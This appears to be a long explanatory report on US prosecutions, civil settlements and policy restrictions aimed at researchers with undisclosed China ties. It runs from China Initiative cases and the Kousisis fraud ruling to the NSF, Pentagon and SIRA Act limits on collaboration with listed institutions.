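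Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, received a much harsher sentence. Agents arrested him in Alaska in May 2020 as he was about to board a charter flight to China, carrying laptops, phones, silver bars and the deeds to property there. According to a University of Virginia case list, he was accused of scheming to use $4.1 million in NIH grants to develop expertise in China while hiding a job there under a talent programme. Zheng pleaded guilty that November to making false statements. In May 2021 a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay more than $3.8 million to NIH and Ohio State.

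Eight weeks before the charges against Zheng became public, prosecutors announced a similar case elsewhere in Ohio. They accused Qing Wang, a researcher at the Cleveland Clinic, of hiding a post at a university in Wuhan and Chinese grants for work that NIH was also funding. The sum at issue was $3.6 million. Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021, two months after Zheng's sentencing, so an announcement alone was a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

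### Why some charges held

The charges were most likely to hold when a researcher had lied in answer to a direct question from the government. Lieber and Ang both did this, and neither could plausibly blame a confusing form. It is also easier to prove that such a lie was material, because a federal investigator who asks a question is trying to decide something. None of the convictions depended on proof that China had received a secret. The outcomes also didn't depend on how much the defendant had concealed, since Tao invented a German university and went free.

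Prosecutors also had a strong position on tax and bank charges, which don't depend on a grant's terms or on what an agency wanted to know. Bank records can prove much of the case. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician at Southern Illinois University, went on trial in 2022. The charges over his grant application failed, but the jury convicted him over his tax returns and an undeclared Chinese account, and he received a year's probation. Such charges didn't always hold up, however, and prosecutors dropped the bank-account count against Chen along with the rest.

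The clarity of the disclosure rules also mattered. Hu's university had told him that NASA's ban did not apply to its staff, and the Energy Department's own officials undercut the case against Chen. An innocent reason is harder to imagine for Zheng, who left a Chinese employer and Chinese grants off applications for millions of dollars in medical research funding.

These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and guilty pleas make them harder to interpret. Zheng, Cheng and Ang pleaded guilty instead of contesting the charges. Hu, Chen and Tao did not plead guilty, and no charge against any of them held up. That could mean that the defendants with the weakest defences chose to plead guilty, or that some of those who did would have won if they had fought the charges.

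Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the prosecutions of Hu and Tao turned employment and administrative matters into crimes. That describes both cases fairly. In each, the main victim of the deception, if there was one, was a university whose professor had taken a second job, and a university can discipline or dismiss a professor without involving the FBI. The argument is weaker for Lieber, whom a jury convicted of lying to federal agencies about a contract worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Whether prosecutors looked for such lies mainly among people of Chinese descent is a separate dispute.

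### Fraud without a loss after Kousisis

In May 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* removed one of the two grounds on which Varlan had acquitted Hu. The case concerned two contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required the painting company to buy some supplies from a "disadvantaged" business, a category mostly reserved for firms owned by women and members of minority groups. Stamatios Kousisis, a manager at the company, promised to do so, but he used the chosen supplier only to pass on invoices from others. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. A jury convicted Kousisis and the company of wire fraud. They appealed, arguing that Pennsylvania had received exactly the paintwork it paid for.

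All nine justices upheld the convictions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, pointed out that the statute punishes schemes to "obtain" money by false pretences and does not mention loss. An art collector who pays a fair price for a sculpture has still obtained it. A person who lies to get a contract therefore commits fraud if the lie is material, even if the other party gets full value. Barrett listed *Takhalov*, the case of the neighbour and the quarters, among the decisions that took the view the Court rejected.

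The effect depends on where a case arises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), the appeals court that covers Tennessee had required an intent to cause economic loss, while the one that covers Kansas had not. A judge in Knoxville could no longer acquit someone like Hu on the grounds that NASA was happy with the research. Hu's own acquittal is final.

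Hu's other defence would still work, because *Kousisis* does not allow courts to convict someone who did not know the rule. But fewer researchers could use it now, because NASA's guidebook for applicants has stated since 2021 that the ban covers Chinese universities, and grants offices have had years of warnings. A professor who had read that guidance and hid a paid post in Beijing to get a NASA grant would be at much greater risk of conviction than Hu was.

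The lie would still have to be material, and the Supreme Court did not decide what that means for wire fraud. The painting company wanted the traditional test, which treats a lie as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it. The government proposed a test that sounds stricter, asking whether the lie went to "the very essence" of the bargain. Barrett did not choose between them, because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material. NYU's *Experts Discuss the Implications of the Supreme Court's Recent Expansion* (2025) observed that the justices seemed to agree only on the question of economic loss.

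Under the traditional test, a hidden Chinese post would probably be material to a NASA grant. Officials at NASA and JPL testified in Hu's case that they would have stopped to take advice if they had known of it. Under the stricter test, materiality is less certain. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the supplier requirement was material even in *Kousisis*, since the contracts were "for bridge repairs, not minority hiring". A defence lawyer could make the same argument about a grant for laser research. Prosecutors would have a good reply, because Congress has forbidden NASA to fund bilateral work with China at all, so the condition determines whether the agency may legally pay. That reply is strongest if the NASA project itself involved a Chinese partner, and weaker if the professor, like Hu, only held a job in China and did the NASA work in Tennessee.

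NASA's own behaviour could also help a defendant. Thomas cited an earlier ruling that if the government regularly pays in full despite knowing that someone has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence the requirement is not material. NASA kept funding Hu's 2018 agreement after its investigator had joined the case. A defence lawyer would point to this, although a single payment during a secret investigation is not a regular practice.

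Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but feared that the majority's approach could make harmless lies felonies. In his example, a babysitter hides her criminal record to get a job and then looks after the children well. Barrett relied on the requirement that a lie be material to keep such cases out of court, but until the justices define materiality, much will depend on prosecutors' judgement.

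*Kousisis* matters less to the other cases. It would not have saved the case against Chen if the Energy Department would have funded him anyway. It might strengthen the argument that someone like Tao kept a full-time salary by deceit, but it would not link his blank form to grants the agencies had already awarded. It also would not have saved his false-statement conviction. That offence has never required a loss, and the charge failed because neither agency had a decision left to make.

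## Why did the China Initiative end, and what replaced it?

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022, five months after Anming Hu's acquittal and a month after it dropped the case against Gang Chen. Matthew Olsen, the new head of the division that ran it, announced the decision in a speech at George Mason University. Government lawyers have since won civil settlements from several universities over undeclared foreign ties. By June 2026, defence lawyers were reporting a sharp rise in investigations of individual scientists, most of which had not led to charges.

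### Olsen's review

Olsen took charge of the National Security Division in November 2021 and began a review soon afterwards. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) described the review as forward-looking. Its main question was whether the Initiative still suited the department's priorities, and it did not address whether particular prosecutions had been fair.

Olsen concluded that the Initiative was "not the right approach", partly because China was not the only problem. Belarus had used a fake bomb threat to divert an airliner and arrest a dissident on board, and Iranian agents had plotted to kidnap a journalist living in the United States. He wanted a strategy that covered all such governments, although he said that the Chinese government "stands apart".

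Olsen's other reason was that the Initiative had damaged the department's reputation. He believed "genuine national security concerns" had driven its work, and he said he had found no racial bias, Ambrose reported. But he conceded that grouping the cases under one label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family ties to China differently. He also acknowledged scientists' complaints that the grant cases were creating a chilling atmosphere.

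Olsen gave no figures to support his denial of bias. If the only problem had been perception, a new name might have been enough, but he also changed how the department would handle research cases:

- The National Security Division would actively supervise investigations and prosecutions across the country.
- It would look at the evidence of intent and materiality, and at any link to national or economic security, before choosing between criminal charges and a civil or administrative remedy.
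- If researchers voluntarily corrected an omission and settled the matter with the funding agency, that would count against prosecuting them.

Prosecutors already had to prove intent and materiality in court, and Hu's case had failed partly on intent. The security test was the more important change, because the fraud statutes require no link to national security. A prosecutor who applied the test strictly might have let the universities handle Hu's and Feng Tao's cases. But Olsen did not say how strong the link had to be, and a later head of the division could drop the policy without congressional approval.

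The change did not help researchers already facing trial. Olsen said he was "comfortable with those cases as they stand", and Tao's trial began the following month. Ambrose noted that Olsen did not address claims that some prosecutions had been ill-founded or had violated defendants' rights. Gang Chen, writing in *Science*, called for an end to the Initiative "however it is repositioned by the DOJ".

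Reactions in Congress followed party lines. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, called the Initiative the "wrong solution to a real problem". Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, said that ending it showed the Biden administration did not understand the threat from the Chinese Communist Party.

### The argument over profiling

Critics accused the department of choosing suspects by ancestry. Nearly 90% of the defendants in *MIT Technology Review*'s database were of Chinese heritage, but that doesn't prove the accusation, since a programme aimed at China will mostly reach people with ties to China. A better test is whether prosecutors treated suspects differently based on ancestry.

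In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim tried to measure this, working with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. He collected the available cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020, which involved 276 defendants. Court records do not usually give a defendant's race, so Kim's team sorted the defendants by name: 137 Western (including Hispanic and Eastern European), 104 Chinese, 25 other Asian and 10 Arabic or unclear. When comparing outcomes, he left out pending cases, including those of 17 people charged while abroad.

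| | Western names | Asian names, including Chinese | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 26% | 25% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| Summons to court instead of arrest | 62% | 31% | 22% |
| Bail refused | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Justice Department press release about the charges | 51% | 80% | 83% |

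The first row is the most important because prosecutors should have won about equally often if they had required equally strong evidence against everyone. Their higher failure rate against defendants with Asian names suggests that they accepted weaker evidence in those cases, which is the lower standard that Olsen said was only a perception. Among Asian defendants whom Kim counted as American citizens, the failure rate was one third.

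Other explanations are possible. Kim's summary calls these people "falsely accused", but he acknowledges in the text that prosecutors sometimes drop a case because a judge has excluded key evidence. Cases involving China may also be harder to prove. Economic espionage charges require proof of a foreign connection as well as a theft, and 81% of the 31 people who faced them were of Chinese descent. Investigations of foreign spying can also depend on classified evidence, which intelligence agencies are often reluctant to let prosecutors use in court. Kim did not compare cases of similar difficulty, so his figures cannot separate bias from these obstacles.

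The sentencing gap is weaker evidence because Kim could not account for the value of the stolen secrets, which affects the recommended sentence. His averages also do not support his claim that other Asian defendants were punished more harshly. He suspected this was because they looked like the "Chinese spy" that Americans had learned to fear. If the people convicted had roughly the same mix of names as the whole group, the other Asian defendants received only about six months on average, half the Western figure. The same rough calculation suggests that about 30% of them were never convicted of a serious offence, which would fit Kim's suspicion better, but that is only a handful of people.

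Kim's study also contains little about professors, because it covers charges of stealing trade secrets and only 3% of the cases involved alleged thefts from universities or government research institutions. Most of the cases began before the Initiative. The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 16% before 2009 to more than half afterwards, so the turn towards China began about a decade before Sessions announced the Initiative.

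In *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, Gorski and Toomey also argue that bias could produce weak cases, because investigators who start from a suspicion tend to fit the facts to it and overlook innocent explanations. In Hu's case, the FBI agent admitted at trial that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. In July 2021 the department dropped visa fraud cases against five Chinese researchers after the disclosure of a report that included doubts from the FBI's own analysts. They doubted that the visa form's question about military service was clear enough for scientists at military hospitals and universities.

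Pressure from Washington may have made this worse. *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026) says that Olsen's predecessor directed every US attorney's district in 2020 to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft, with no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in all of them. Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but argues that work on disclosure forms takes time from the much smaller number of cases involving actual spies.

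### The case for the Initiative

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a defence of the programme nine days after Olsen's speech, titled *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* (Ellis, 2022). Ellis argued that most defendants were of Chinese descent because China's recruiters had sought out such people. Many talent programmes distinguish between "foreign" experts, such as Charles Lieber, and "overseas" experts, who are of Chinese descent whatever their citizenship. Ellis compared the cases with investigations of the Irish Republican Army in the 1970s and 1980s, which probably involved more Irish Americans because the group sought recruits among them.

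This is a good answer to the 90% figure, especially for the research-integrity cases, many of which involved talent programmes. But it doesn't explain why cases against defendants with Asian names failed more often, or show that prosecutors treated people alike once China had recruited them. To test that, someone would need to compare researchers of different ancestry who had hidden similar Chinese posts, or hidden posts in China with hidden posts elsewhere. Neither Kim nor Ellis did this. Lieber's conviction shows that prosecutors would pursue a white professor at Harvard, but it is only one case.

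Ellis also thought the press had paid too much attention to the academic cases. He counted 16 prosecutions for economic espionage or trade-secret theft and 12 matters involving fraud on universities or grant agencies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal fan blade technology from General Electric's aviation business. The department also made Chinese state media outlets register as foreign agents. Reported spending by agents of the Chinese government rose from under $9 million in 2016 to over $60 million in 2020. Ellis attributed most of the increase to the disclosure of spending that had previously been hidden.

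These are real achievements, but few of them depended on prosecuting professors over grant forms. Olsen promised to keep pursuing spies and unregistered agents, and few of the Initiative's critics objected to that. Ellis's strongest objection to the new policy was that it might weaken deterrence, because he feared universities would conclude that grant fraud no longer mattered. He overstated the change when he wrote that the department was "declining to pursue criminal penalties", since Olsen had kept prosecution as an option. Universities also had another reason to take disclosure seriously, because the government could still sue them.

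### Attempts to revive it

Supporters in Congress have tried to bring the programme back through a separate law and through the budget. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, The Daily Northwestern reported. During the debate, the Democrat Jerrold Nadler called it the failed China Initiative "by another name" (Congressional Record, 2024).

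The bill did not become law, and supporters reintroduced it in February 2025. U.S. Congress' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025) would set up the new initiative in the National Security Division, where the old one had been. Its first listed aim is to curb Chinese spying on American intellectual property and academic institutions. A committee sent an amended version to the full House on 15 June 2026.

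The attempt to revive the Initiative through the budget failed. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to approve its Justice Department spending bill, and the accompanying report directed the department to restore the Initiative's policies. Such reports are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee will decide their next budget. Committee chair Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). Eighty-two civil rights and advocacy groups and more than 1,000 academics opposed it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026).

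Negotiators left the instruction out of the final bill, which the House passed on 8 January 2026 by 397 votes to 28, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Funding America's Strength* (2026) records. The same law renewed the Wolf Amendment. Opponents of the Initiative credited their campaign with the omission, and it may well have helped. The vote does not show how members felt about the Initiative, because the bill also funded several large departments.

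The Justice Department could revive the programme without Congress, since Sessions created it without a new law and Olsen ended it in a speech. An act of Congress would mainly make the programme harder for a future attorney general to end.

### Civil claims against universities

The government can also use the False Claims Act against a university that has hidden a professor's foreign ties. A civil claim is easier to win than a prosecution because the government has to show only that its account is probably true, not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. It also need not prove a deliberate lie, because reckless disregard for the truth is enough. It must still show that the falsehood was material.

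Universities have strong reasons to settle. They can afford to pay, they depend on federal grants, and losing in court could cost them much more. For the government, a settlement brings in money without any risk that a judge will reject its reading of the disclosure rules.

The largest of these settlements have involved several researchers. Stanford paid $1.9 million over grants from five agencies, including NASA, according to the Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The government alleged that Stanford's grant proposals did not disclose foreign funding for 12 faculty members. Ohio State University denied allegations about a former professor, C.K. Shum, and members of his laboratory but agreed to pay $2.1 million, according to The College Fix's *Ohio State U. to pay $2.1M*. Shum was leading a NASA-funded project.

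Smaller settlements followed the same pattern. In July 2024 the University of Maryland agreed to pay $500,000 over grants from the army and the National Science Foundation, according to the Department of Justice's *University of Maryland, College Park Agrees to Pay $500,000 to Resolve Allegations*. That September the State University of New York's research foundation settled for $313,574. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon, the government alleged that a scientist named Min, who led three federally funded projects, had hidden a job at Wuhan University, a place in a talent programme and Chinese government funding. The University at Albany had already dismissed Min because of the investigation.

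### The University of Delaware

The settlement most relevant to the Wolf Amendment came in December 2024 and concerned a NASA grant to the University of Delaware. The grant, awarded in June 2020, was for a data centre that would use satellite images to study coastal and environmental changes. One of the investigators was Xiao-Hai Yan, a marine scientist who had worked at the university since the 1980s.

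According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the university had certified that it would not use the grant to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate" with China. The government contended that this certification was false from June 2020 to August 2023 because Yan was affiliated with China throughout. It alleged that he was on the faculty of Xiamen University, held a special professorship there under the Thousand Talents Plan, and had applied for and received money from China's national science foundation and its State Oceanic Administration.

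The university agreed to pay $715,580 without admitting liability. Half of that was restitution, so the total was double the restitution amount, while the False Claims Act allows triple. The government did not concede that its claims were weak, and no judge considered them because no lawsuit was filed.

Yan, who had retired that September at 72, disputed the allegations in a statement to WHYY, the local public broadcaster, which reported it in *University of Delaware to pay $716K to settle claims*. He denied being on Xiamen's faculty and said that he had been selected for the talent programme but had decided not to take part. He said his only connection with Xiamen was short visits that he had disclosed to the University of Delaware, including its president. He put the NASA grant at $750,000 and called its work "entirely unrelated to any Chinese universities".

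The university almost certainly knew about the partnership itself. It had worked with Xiamen since 2008, and in 2019 its own news service praised Yan's part in the partnership and described the joint remote sensing centre he directed. But in its response to the settlement, the university said that it relied partly on "the candor and complete disclosures" of the people involved in a grant. It called the payment a "strategic decision" to avoid costly litigation.

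If Yan told the university everything, it knew the facts when it gave NASA a false assurance, which strengthens the claim against the university and weakens any case against him. If he hid the job and the Chinese grants, the university has a better excuse, although its own publicity should have prompted it to ask him about Xiamen.

The government's theory was close to the one that had failed against Hu. In the agreement, the government does not allege that anyone in China worked on the NASA project or received any of its money. It treats the assurance as false solely because of Yan's affiliations. That fits NASA's view that the ban depends on where people work, but the assurance was about how the university would use the grant. A court might have sided with the university on this point. It might also have noted that NASA had been telling universities since 2012 that the ban covered Chinese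 universities. The settlement left both questions open.

The agreement protects the university from further civil claims for money over the same conduct, but it does not protect Yan or anyone else who worked on the grant. The government kept the right to bring criminal charges and to suspend the university from federal awards. The university also promised to help investigate individuals by encouraging staff to give interviews and handing over documents on request. The university that submitted the form can therefore end up helping the government build a case against a professor in this position.

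In his foreword to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, Frank Wolf called for criminal as well as civil and administrative penalties for breaches of his amendment.

### "China Initiative 2.0"

On 23 June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who had defended Gang Chen, told an online panel that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Some of Fisher's clients had had their homes searched, and border officers had stopped others.

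Clay Zhu, another lawyer on the panel, said that the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution to civil enforcement, which he described as less visible but more effective (Samson 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). The university settlements described above support the part about civil enforcement, though most of them date from before President Trump's second term.

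The rise in investigations is harder to confirm. Fisher was describing his own caseload, and because he is known for defending Chen, worried scientists will come to him whether or not the total is rising. The panel's host, the Asian American Scholar Forum, campaigns against such investigations. The Justice Department does not normally confirm that an investigation exists, so there is no official count to check his account against.

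In March 2025 federal agents searched two homes linked to Xiaofeng Wang, a cybersecurity professor at Indiana University, which abruptly dismissed him and his wife. That November officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport arrested Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at the same university, on suspicion of smuggling samples of *E. coli* bacteria and concealing his membership of the Chinese Communist Party. Xiang spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was deported to China. His case was about smuggled biological material, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a professor who omits a position in China from a form.

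Funding agencies have also acted without going to court. The Daily Northwestern reported that the National Science Foundation suspended 24 grants and ended 16 others between 2019 and October 2023 after investigating foreign affiliations, most of them Chinese. Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, lost her funding and her laboratory after an inquiry by the National Institutes of Health. She took her own life in July 2024.

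According to Seth, Wang Danhao, a Chinese semiconductor researcher, died at the University of Michigan in March 2026, shortly after being questioned by federal officers. The timing does not show that the questioning caused the death.

The policy Olsen announced in 2022 would offer limited protection to the researchers Fisher described, even if the department still followed it. Its criteria mainly guide decisions about whether to bring criminal charges. A search or an interview comes before that decision, and a scientist can lose a job because of it even if no charges follow. State investigators never had to follow the policy.

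## Are other research funders adopting NASA's ban?

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon are also restricting joint research with China, but neither has copied NASA's rule. NASA forbids bilateral work with any Chinese institution, but generally allows the same work if a partner from a third country joins. The newer rules forbid work with institutions on a restricted entity list, a government list of foreign organisations that Americans may not deal with freely. NSF's planned ban and the main bill in Congress have no exception for multilateral work.

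Suppose a professor has grants from both NASA and NSF. A paper written only with Tsinghua University in Beijing, which was not on the lists in mid-July 2026, would break NASA's rule but not NSF's. A paper with Beihang University and the University of Toronto would generally satisfy NASA's rule but would break NSF's, because Beihang is on the Entity List.

| Measure | Partners it rules out | Status in early December 2026 |
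|---|---|---|
| NASA's restriction | Any Chinese institution, if the work is bilateral | In force since 2011 |
| Pentagon funding ban | Institutions on the Pentagon's own list | In force |
| NSF's ban | Organisations on any of 12 lists, and their employees | Announced; NSF's guidance still in draft |
| SIRA Act | Organisations on any of 14 lists or others like them, and people "associated" with them | Bill in Congress |
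| White House budget office's grants rule | "Countries of concern", including China | Proposed, but blocked by Congress until 11 December |

### How an institution gets on a list

The two lists that matter most to universities work differently. The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control. Officials from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, can add an organisation by majority vote if they have reasonable cause to believe it has acted, or is likely to act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Removing an organisation takes a unanimous vote.

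The Pentagon keeps a list specifically for research, called the Section 1286 list after part of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. It covers foreign institutions that the Pentagon accuses of making federally funded research more likely to be misused. The July 2026 version has 130 names, most of them Chinese and a few Iranian or Russian, according to *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (Hollingsworth, 2026).

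NSF wants to use both of these lists and ten more, by Ohio State University's count. Some have little to do with science. The Federal Communications Commission's list, for example, covers telecommunications equipment that the government considers unsafe in American networks.

In *NSF Ban on Chinese Entities Seriously Harms US–China Scientific Cooperation*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, Hu (2026) objects that NSF is using these lists beyond their purpose. The Entity List does not stop Americans from publishing basic research with a listed university, because export rules exempt published research. The Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies, which Hu says includes the AI company Baidu, only keeps those companies out of the military's supply chain.

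Hu is right that the lists have other purposes, and the University of California, San Francisco also warns its researchers that the legal restrictions differ from list to list. A listing may therefore be weak evidence that joint research with the organisation is dangerous. The Section 1286 list is the best suited to judging that risk. The lists' other purposes do not make NSF's ban unlawful, since a funder can set conditions that go beyond export law.

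### The NSF ban

Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF used to weigh the risks of a collaboration against its benefits. On 8 July 2026, NSF told researchers in a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that safeguards were no longer sufficient for organisations on the lists and that it would not fund research with them or their employees.

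The ban also restricts the senior researchers on a grant, who may not hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research funding from one while the grant lasts. The letter does not limit this to positions and funding connected with the NSF project, so an honorary professorship in an unrelated field could disqualify someone.

Universities and senior researchers will have to certify that they comply when they apply for a grant. The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that a false certification could lead to a claim under the False Claims Act. It would also be harder for a professor to use the defence that worked for Anming Hu, that he had not known NASA's rule applied to him, after personally certifying compliance with a ban on named institutions.

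But NSF has not defined "collaboration". Steptoe tells universities to check joint publications, visiting scholars and shared data in case the term covers them, and notes that the ban might extend to existing grants. Researchers have also asked whether the ban would cover a conversation at a conference, according to Guancha's *New US Research Rules Would Ban Almost All Cooperation With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Kevin Wozniak of COGR said that sharing a byline does not necessarily mean collaborating.

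The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already counts co-authorship as one sign of collaboration, Guancha reported. The NIH has told some grant holders that they need advance approval for papers with authors at foreign institutions, even if all the research took place in the United States, according to *Several Chinese Universities Blacklisted* (2026), an article from the Chinese medical website DXY. That requirement is not limited to institutions in China or to those on any list.

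NSF planned to start its ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, but the start date for grants depends on a new edition of its grant guidance that was still a draft in late November. NSF received more than 3,000 comments on the first version and published a revised one on 28 October, with comments due by 27 November, according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies.

Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF's revision dropped changes based on a proposal from the White House budget office. This did not in itself remove the ban on listed organisations, which NSF had instead justified by pointing to the Pentagon's practice.

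### The Pentagon's audits

The defence act for fiscal year 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and the following year's act extended the restrictions, according to the Association of American Universities.

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing funding. It did not name the universities, but an official told Hollingsworth that they included Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins.

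Two months later the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to institutions on its list. They had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions" (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026). In a Select Committee press release (*Moolenaar*, 2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, described the result as the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities. That may be an overstatement, because the Pentagon did not say that each action ended a separate project, and its list also includes Russian and Iranian institutions.

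Universities ended some of these partnerships as a precaution, even though the organisations involved were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for doing more than the minimum. Because a university can lose money by keeping a risky partnership and may earn public praise by ending a harmless one, its administrators have much the same incentive as managers at NASA's Ames centre had in 2013.

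Higher education groups opposed the audit, according to The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, said the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped create the first version of the list, and most of its members had since moved away from research with the institutions on it. She also feared that the government would hold universities liable for partnerships that predated the list.

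The results partly support her, because 80 actions among 30 large universities is fewer than three each on average. But they show that some ties to listed institutions had continued despite years of warnings. Without details of the projects, it is impossible to tell whether the audits stopped sensitive research or ended old, unused agreements.

### The SIRA Act and its predecessor

Moolenaar wants to apply the list model to every federal research grant. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act, would bar anyone working under a federal award from spending that money on research collaboration with a listed organisation or "an individual associated with" one. The bill does not define "associated", so the term could cover a student or a part-time adviser as well as an employee.

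Unlike NSF, the bill's drafters did define collaboration, and they defined it very broadly. It includes:

- writing papers together;
- sharing data, materials or research results, including access to datasets and software;
- running joint laboratories;
- exchanging staff, hosting visiting scholars or jointly supervising students.

An agency could add other arrangements. The law firm Choate says in *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026) that the definition covers routine activities. The part on data and software could be awkward for AI researchers, who often post their code and test sets publicly. Unlike NASA's guidance, the SIRA Act has no exemption for public websites, so a cautious university might wonder whether a public download counts as giving a listed laboratory access. OSTP would have to settle this in the guidance the bill requires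 it to write.

The bill's waiver requirements are easier to meet than those for NASA's certification. An agency head could allow a collaboration if it is essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that could not reasonably be achieved another way. The agency would notify Congress within 30 days after allowing it, whereas NASA must notify Congress beforehand and meet the "no risk" standard. But waivers could be as rare as NASA's certifications if agency heads are reluctant to take personal responsibility for a Chinese partnership.

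Moolenaar's previous attempt, the SAFE Research Act of 2025, was harsher on individual scientists. It would have denied federal funding to people who had worked with partners linked to China or other hostile states in the previous five years, so a scientist could have lost a grant over a paper that was lawful when it appeared. The House included the measure in its defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final act. Guancha reported that the Stanford physicist Peter Michelson organised hundreds of colleagues to sign a letter against the measure.

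The SIRA Act restricts only how researchers spend federal money and does not penalise past collaboration, which answers one of the strongest objections to the earlier bill. The bill has made little progress. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate on 14 May 2026 without co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026). The House version went to the science committee five days later, and in October Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass it.

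Congress could also put restrictions into the next defence act, as it did with the Section 1286 list. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act for fiscal year 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

The *Frank Wolf Space Security Act*, the House bill that would make NASA's ban permanent, keeps the older model of restricting a whole country. It would change little while Congress keeps renewing the ban every year, but a later Congress would have to repeal the law to end the ban.

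### A proposal closer to NASA's rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has proposed a rule for all federal grants that is closer to NASA's model. The May 2026 draft would prohibit using federal funds to collaborate with "countries of concern", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*. China is the most prominent of these countries.

The choice of model would determine whether an American grant holder could work with the chemist Omar Yaghi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 and recently moved from Berkeley to Tsinghua. NSF's planned ban would still allow it because Tsinghua was not on a list when NSF announced the ban. OMB's rule would prohibit it, Guancha reported.

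A spending rider, Section 157 of the stopgap funding law, bars OMB from issuing the proposed rule, or one substantially like it, until 11 December 2026. The American Institute of Biological Sciences warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that other agencies are writing parts of the rule into their own policies. It wants Congress to extend the block and apply it to those agencies too.

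Most of the opposition concerns parts of the rule that have nothing to do with China, such as a provision letting political appointees overrule scientific reviewers. AAU (2026) argues that the rule would significantly change how Congress, the agencies and grant recipients deal with one another. Congress's temporary block is therefore poor evidence that its members want to protect collaborations with China.

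### Moolenaar's case and his critics

On 13 October the Select Committee published a report replying to opponents of the SIRA Act. According to its press release, *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the committee rejects claims that tighter rules would damage academic freedom, hold back innovation and burden universities. It also denies that universities can police themselves. Besides the SIRA Act, it recommends more monitoring of grants after agencies award them, rewards for universities with strong safeguards, and more use of suspension and debarment.

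As evidence, the committee released more than 700 pages of records from NSF's inspector general. They describe researchers who hid Chinese jobs, pay and talent programme contracts, in some cases for years and across several grants.

These records are good evidence that universities sometimes miss serious conflicts, but weaker evidence for banning collaboration, because the researchers broke existing rules by concealing their ties. A ban would mostly affect people who declare their Chinese partners. Someone willing to hide a salary from Wuhan could also sign a false certification, so better checking would probably do more than a ban to catch them.

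The committee's argument for a common standard is more persuasive. Researchers now have to follow different rules for different funders, and a single list with a clear definition of collaboration would be easier to obey. NSF likewise says that aligning its policy with the Pentagon's will reduce paperwork. But the SIRA Act uses 14 lists, maintained by several agencies, and leaves room for more. Steptoe advises universities to screen their research partners against the lists and have a central office review professors' NSF applications, which will be a lot of work, at least at first.

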